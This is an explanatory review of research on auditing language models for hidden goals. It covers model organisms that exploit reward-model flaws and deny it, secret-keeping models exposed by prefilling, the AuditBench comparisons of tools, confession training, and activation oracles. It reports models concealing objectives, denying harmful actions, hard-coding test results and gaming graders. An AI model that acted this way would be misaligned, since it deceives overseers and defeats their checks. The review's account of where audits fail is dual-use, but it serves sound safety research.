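In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit fictional flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's responses during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to responses with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. The trained model also learned to conceal that it was exploiting these flaws. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective.

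In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. To counter this, the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data mattered most, and neither depends on the model answering honestly.

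Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and questioned it before and after concealment training. In one conversation, the user asked why the assistant had given a figure both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28. Before concealment training, the model attributed the habit to a bias in the reward models. Afterwards, it answered that odds were simply a way of expressing probabilities that it found helpful. It still exploited the reward models' flaws about as often as before.

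This makes withholding the most likely reason for the second answer. The comparison can't rule out that the question no longer activated what the model knew, but the model probably didn't lack access to that knowledge entirely.

The first answer may not have been grounded either. The model had learned about the flaws from synthetic documents, so it could have repeated their account without using whatever made it write the odds. Some evidence suggests a closer link between the explanation and the behaviour. The researchers left five flaws out of the training that rewarded exploitation, but the model still learned to exploit them, knowing about them only from the documents. For these five, the stored descriptions probably contributed to both the behaviour and the explanation. An internal feature was also active when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents, but the feature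 responds to chemistry terms too, and the researchers didn't intervene on it.

### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to use a secret and deny knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to answer very briefly. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man), although the user never states a gender.

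The models clearly used the information they were trained to hide. On multiple-choice questions where the right answer depended on the user's gender, the third model did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender. When asked directly, the models mostly refused to answer, and these refusals gave the auditor, a smaller language model, no useful information.

*Prefilling* was much more effective. The auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. Prefilling identified the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time, as did making the model write the user's side of the conversation. (Random guessing would get the gender right half of the time.) The same weights therefore produced a denial or the secret depending on how the reply began. So the model had access to these two secrets, and withholding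 is the natural explanation for its denials.

The secret word was harder to obtain, and every method largely failed on direct questions, partly because training had strongly suppressed one particular English word. Prefilling worked notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues also looked for the secrets in the activations. The logit lens and similar tools helped considerably when the model was using its secret in an ordinary conversation, but less when someone asked the model to reveal it. A model needs to represent "gold" to give a hint about it, but it can refuse to answer without representing it. Here, the question does change what the model computes, so an auditor who examined the activations only while asking about the secret could wrongly conclude that there was none.

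These tools performed much better in an earlier draft of the study, when the training data for the word game contained little besides the game itself. This left an unrealistically strong trace in the activations, so Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as many unrelated conversations.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench covers a wider range of hidden behaviours, from flattering the user to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B twice, once with conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and once with documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

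The models' answers before this last step are the most informative about access. All the models trained on documents frequently confessed. Most of those trained on demonstrations did not confess reliably, even though they hadn't yet learned to hide anything. Some of these confessed after prefilling, so they had at least partial access. The others may have learned a behavior without learning to report it, like Atkinson and colleagues' models, which made good decisions long before they could report the preferences behind them.

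When a demonstration-trained model denies something after concealment training, it could be withholding the information or could lack access to it. Only the answers it gave before that training help to tell which. With a real model, an auditor usually has no earlier version whose answers are known to be candid.

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model 16 times. After each investigation, the agent could make ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

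| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A large set of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A large set of contexts in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A large set of prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from the testing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

A separate model generated the many different inputs for the three best tools. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with ordinary chat.

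Using ordinary chat, the agent found the hidden behaviour more than a third of the time, although the models rarely confessed. Behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion are visible in normal replies, so the agent could find them by watching what the model did. Questioning a model can therefore elicit the behaviour even when the model's answers are worthless as reports about it.

Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Making a model more willing to confess doesn't necessarily make its confessions depend on what it does. Any such method needs to be tested on models with nothing to hide.

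The training method also made a large difference. Text continuation identified 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, and 82.6% with the stronger. These models may simply be reproducing text similar to their training documents. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

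Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest group, the document-trained models with weaker concealment training, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that lists active features, and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, it discovered the bias in 15 runs with prefilling and in 15 with text continuation.

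The agent also didn't always use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the tool listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better, so these figures depend on the agent as well as the tools.

### Cases where asking is enough

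Models can readily describe habits they haven't learned to deny. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code made statements such as "The code I write is insecure". AuditBench's models trained on demonstrations disclosed their habits less readily, even before they were trained to conceal them, perhaps partly because of the questions. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a confession only if the model named its behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt, whereas a question about code already points to the relevant habit. Insecure code is also a broad theme, and Bozoukov and colleagues showed that a single steering vector can push a model towards such themes. A subtle preference about citations or test cases may be harder to express.

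METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported another success in June 2025. A model that had cheated on a task said, when asked, that this was not what the user wanted. This counts against the explanation that the model cheated because it couldn't understand what the user wanted. But the model could have reached its answer by comparing its solution with the request in the transcript, which another model could also do. The answer therefore doesn't show that the model considered the user's wishes while it was cheating. Similarly, a model that recognises a test when asked may not have recognised it earlier.

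*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) describes work in which OpenAI's o1 mostly kept denying harmful actions when researchers asked follow-up questions.

### Training models to confess

Li, Phuong and Tan tried to reduce such denials by training GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gives a wrong answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly.

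They tested the trained model on long tasks in which the prompt gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep this confidential. In one task, it had to book flights only with American Airlines, even though they cost far more. They measured detection with the F1 score:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. The original GPT-4.1 denied every objective and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 on the most direct question, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

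Honesty about school-level facts had therefore carried over to a very different situation. Li and colleagues then selected difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to say, correctly, that these answers were wrong largely removed the benefit, while training it to say they were right restored much of it. The training seems to work by linking the model's admissions to what it believes, more than to what is true.

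This experiment addresses withholding but provides little evidence about access, because the hidden objective was written in the prompt. The trained model admitted to objectives whether or not it had achieved them, so its answers tracked its instructions rather than its actions. It evidently didn't need to have taken the actions itself, since it detected objectives almost as well, though in less detail, when Li and colleagues gave it transcripts of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. Some of the improvement may also come from weaker obedience, since the model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 72% of the time before the training and 61% after. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause.

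OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar approach for GPT-5 Thinking. After the main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. One reward depends on the quality of the main answer and another only on the honesty of the report, so admitting to a violation doesn't reduce any reward the model gained by cheating. In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with these numbers although the counts were wrong, then admitted in the report that it hadn't complied.

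The model also confessed in kinds of tests that were not in its training data. On average, it broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if it broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

OpenAI also trained a version with an unreliable grader. The model learned to exploit this grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate until they admitted almost all violations. OpenAI attributes this to honest accounts being easier to support with evidence than invented ones. Most of the violations the model failed to admit involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes it hadn't noticed. Rewarding honesty can't directly fix these cases.

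Neither study trained the undesirable objective into the model. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used the Llama version of Marks and colleagues' model, which was trained to have such an objective. They trained an adapter that they switch on only to review a finished response, so it can't affect the response. None of the adapter's training examples contained the fictional flaws.

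| Reviewer | Flags responses that exploit a flaw | Passes responses that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The concealing model | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The concealing model, adapter active throughout | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The concealing model, adapter active only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The reviews often named the specific flaw, and many also mentioned the fictional Oxford study from the synthetic documents. This information therefore remained in the model after concealment training, which strengthens the case that the model had been withholding it.

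It is less clear whether the reviews draw on the state behind each response, as Dietz and colleagues suggest they do. The model had read descriptions of the flaws, so it could have recognised them in anyone's writing. The original Llama doesn't rule this out as a control because it had never read those descriptions. A better control would be a model that had read them but had not written the responses. In the most accurate version, the adapter also changes the activations over the response, so the review doesn't use exactly the states that produced the response.

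The method also transferred poorly to invented statistics unless the training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent such a number as false when writing it, in which case the adapter would have no knowledge to reveal.

### Questioning the activations

Auditors can also try to bypass the model's answers by using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under investigation. Researchers add the recorded activations to an early layer of the copy, at the positions of placeholder tokens, and follow those tokens with a question such as "What is the secret word?" They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the model had received or which words came before the recorded activation.

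In Cywiński and colleagues' tests, oracles did better than all earlier methods on two of the three secrets. Prompting techniques did better on the third, the encoded instruction.

However, an oracle is itself a language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They used two earlier methods, one of which trains a model to answer questions about activations in much the same way. On a common benchmark, the describing model had to name facts such as a country's currency from another copy's activations. With Llama, the trained method and an ordinary copy that saw only the original text were both right 64% of the time. With Ministral, the text-only copy was right 68% of the time and the trained method 61%.

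The researchers then taught the target model facts about invented people. When these people's origins matched their names, the describing model identified their country 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled, this fell to 3%. The describing model was then better at naming the original, stereotypical facts than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. It had apparently recovered each person's name from the activations and guessed the rest.

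In the reverse test, the describing model was given knowledge that the target lacked. It then attributed this knowledge to the target, with answers that matched it in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some matches could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but 45% is hard to explain by guessing.

The secret-word test partly answers this objection. The oracle was made from the model as it was before it learned the secret, so it couldn't have known which word to name and must have gotten some information from the activations. But "gold" is a familiar word, whereas the describing models in Li and colleagues' study never recovered invented attributes that they hadn't learned. An oracle may be able to use activations to identify a concept it already has, but not easily to learn a new one. Oracles also did poorly in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment,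 where they had to detect whether a model recognized a test without saying so, and there was no familiar secret word to find.

*Natural language autoencoders* don't need example questions with known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a short English description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. Their performance is

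1 − average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. Suppose the first copy always writes "the user is angry" when the model is about to refuse. The second copy could learn to turn this phrase into the right activation, and the pair would get a perfect score. The developers discourage arbitrary codes by starting from summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text and penalising large departures from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't make them true. Starting from summaries of the text also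 adds to the concern that the descriptions contain little about the model itself.

Interventions provide a better check. In one experiment, a description of Claude's state at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time, so the described state affected what it wrote.

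The same kind of evidence is harder to interpret for a belief, such as a model's belief that it is being tested. Descriptions mention a test more or less often when researchers steer the model or make a prompt more realistic. But the same changes would occur if the underlying state represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark.

A description can still be a useful lead if auditors can confirm it independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages for no obvious reason, and the descriptions suggested the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the developers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.
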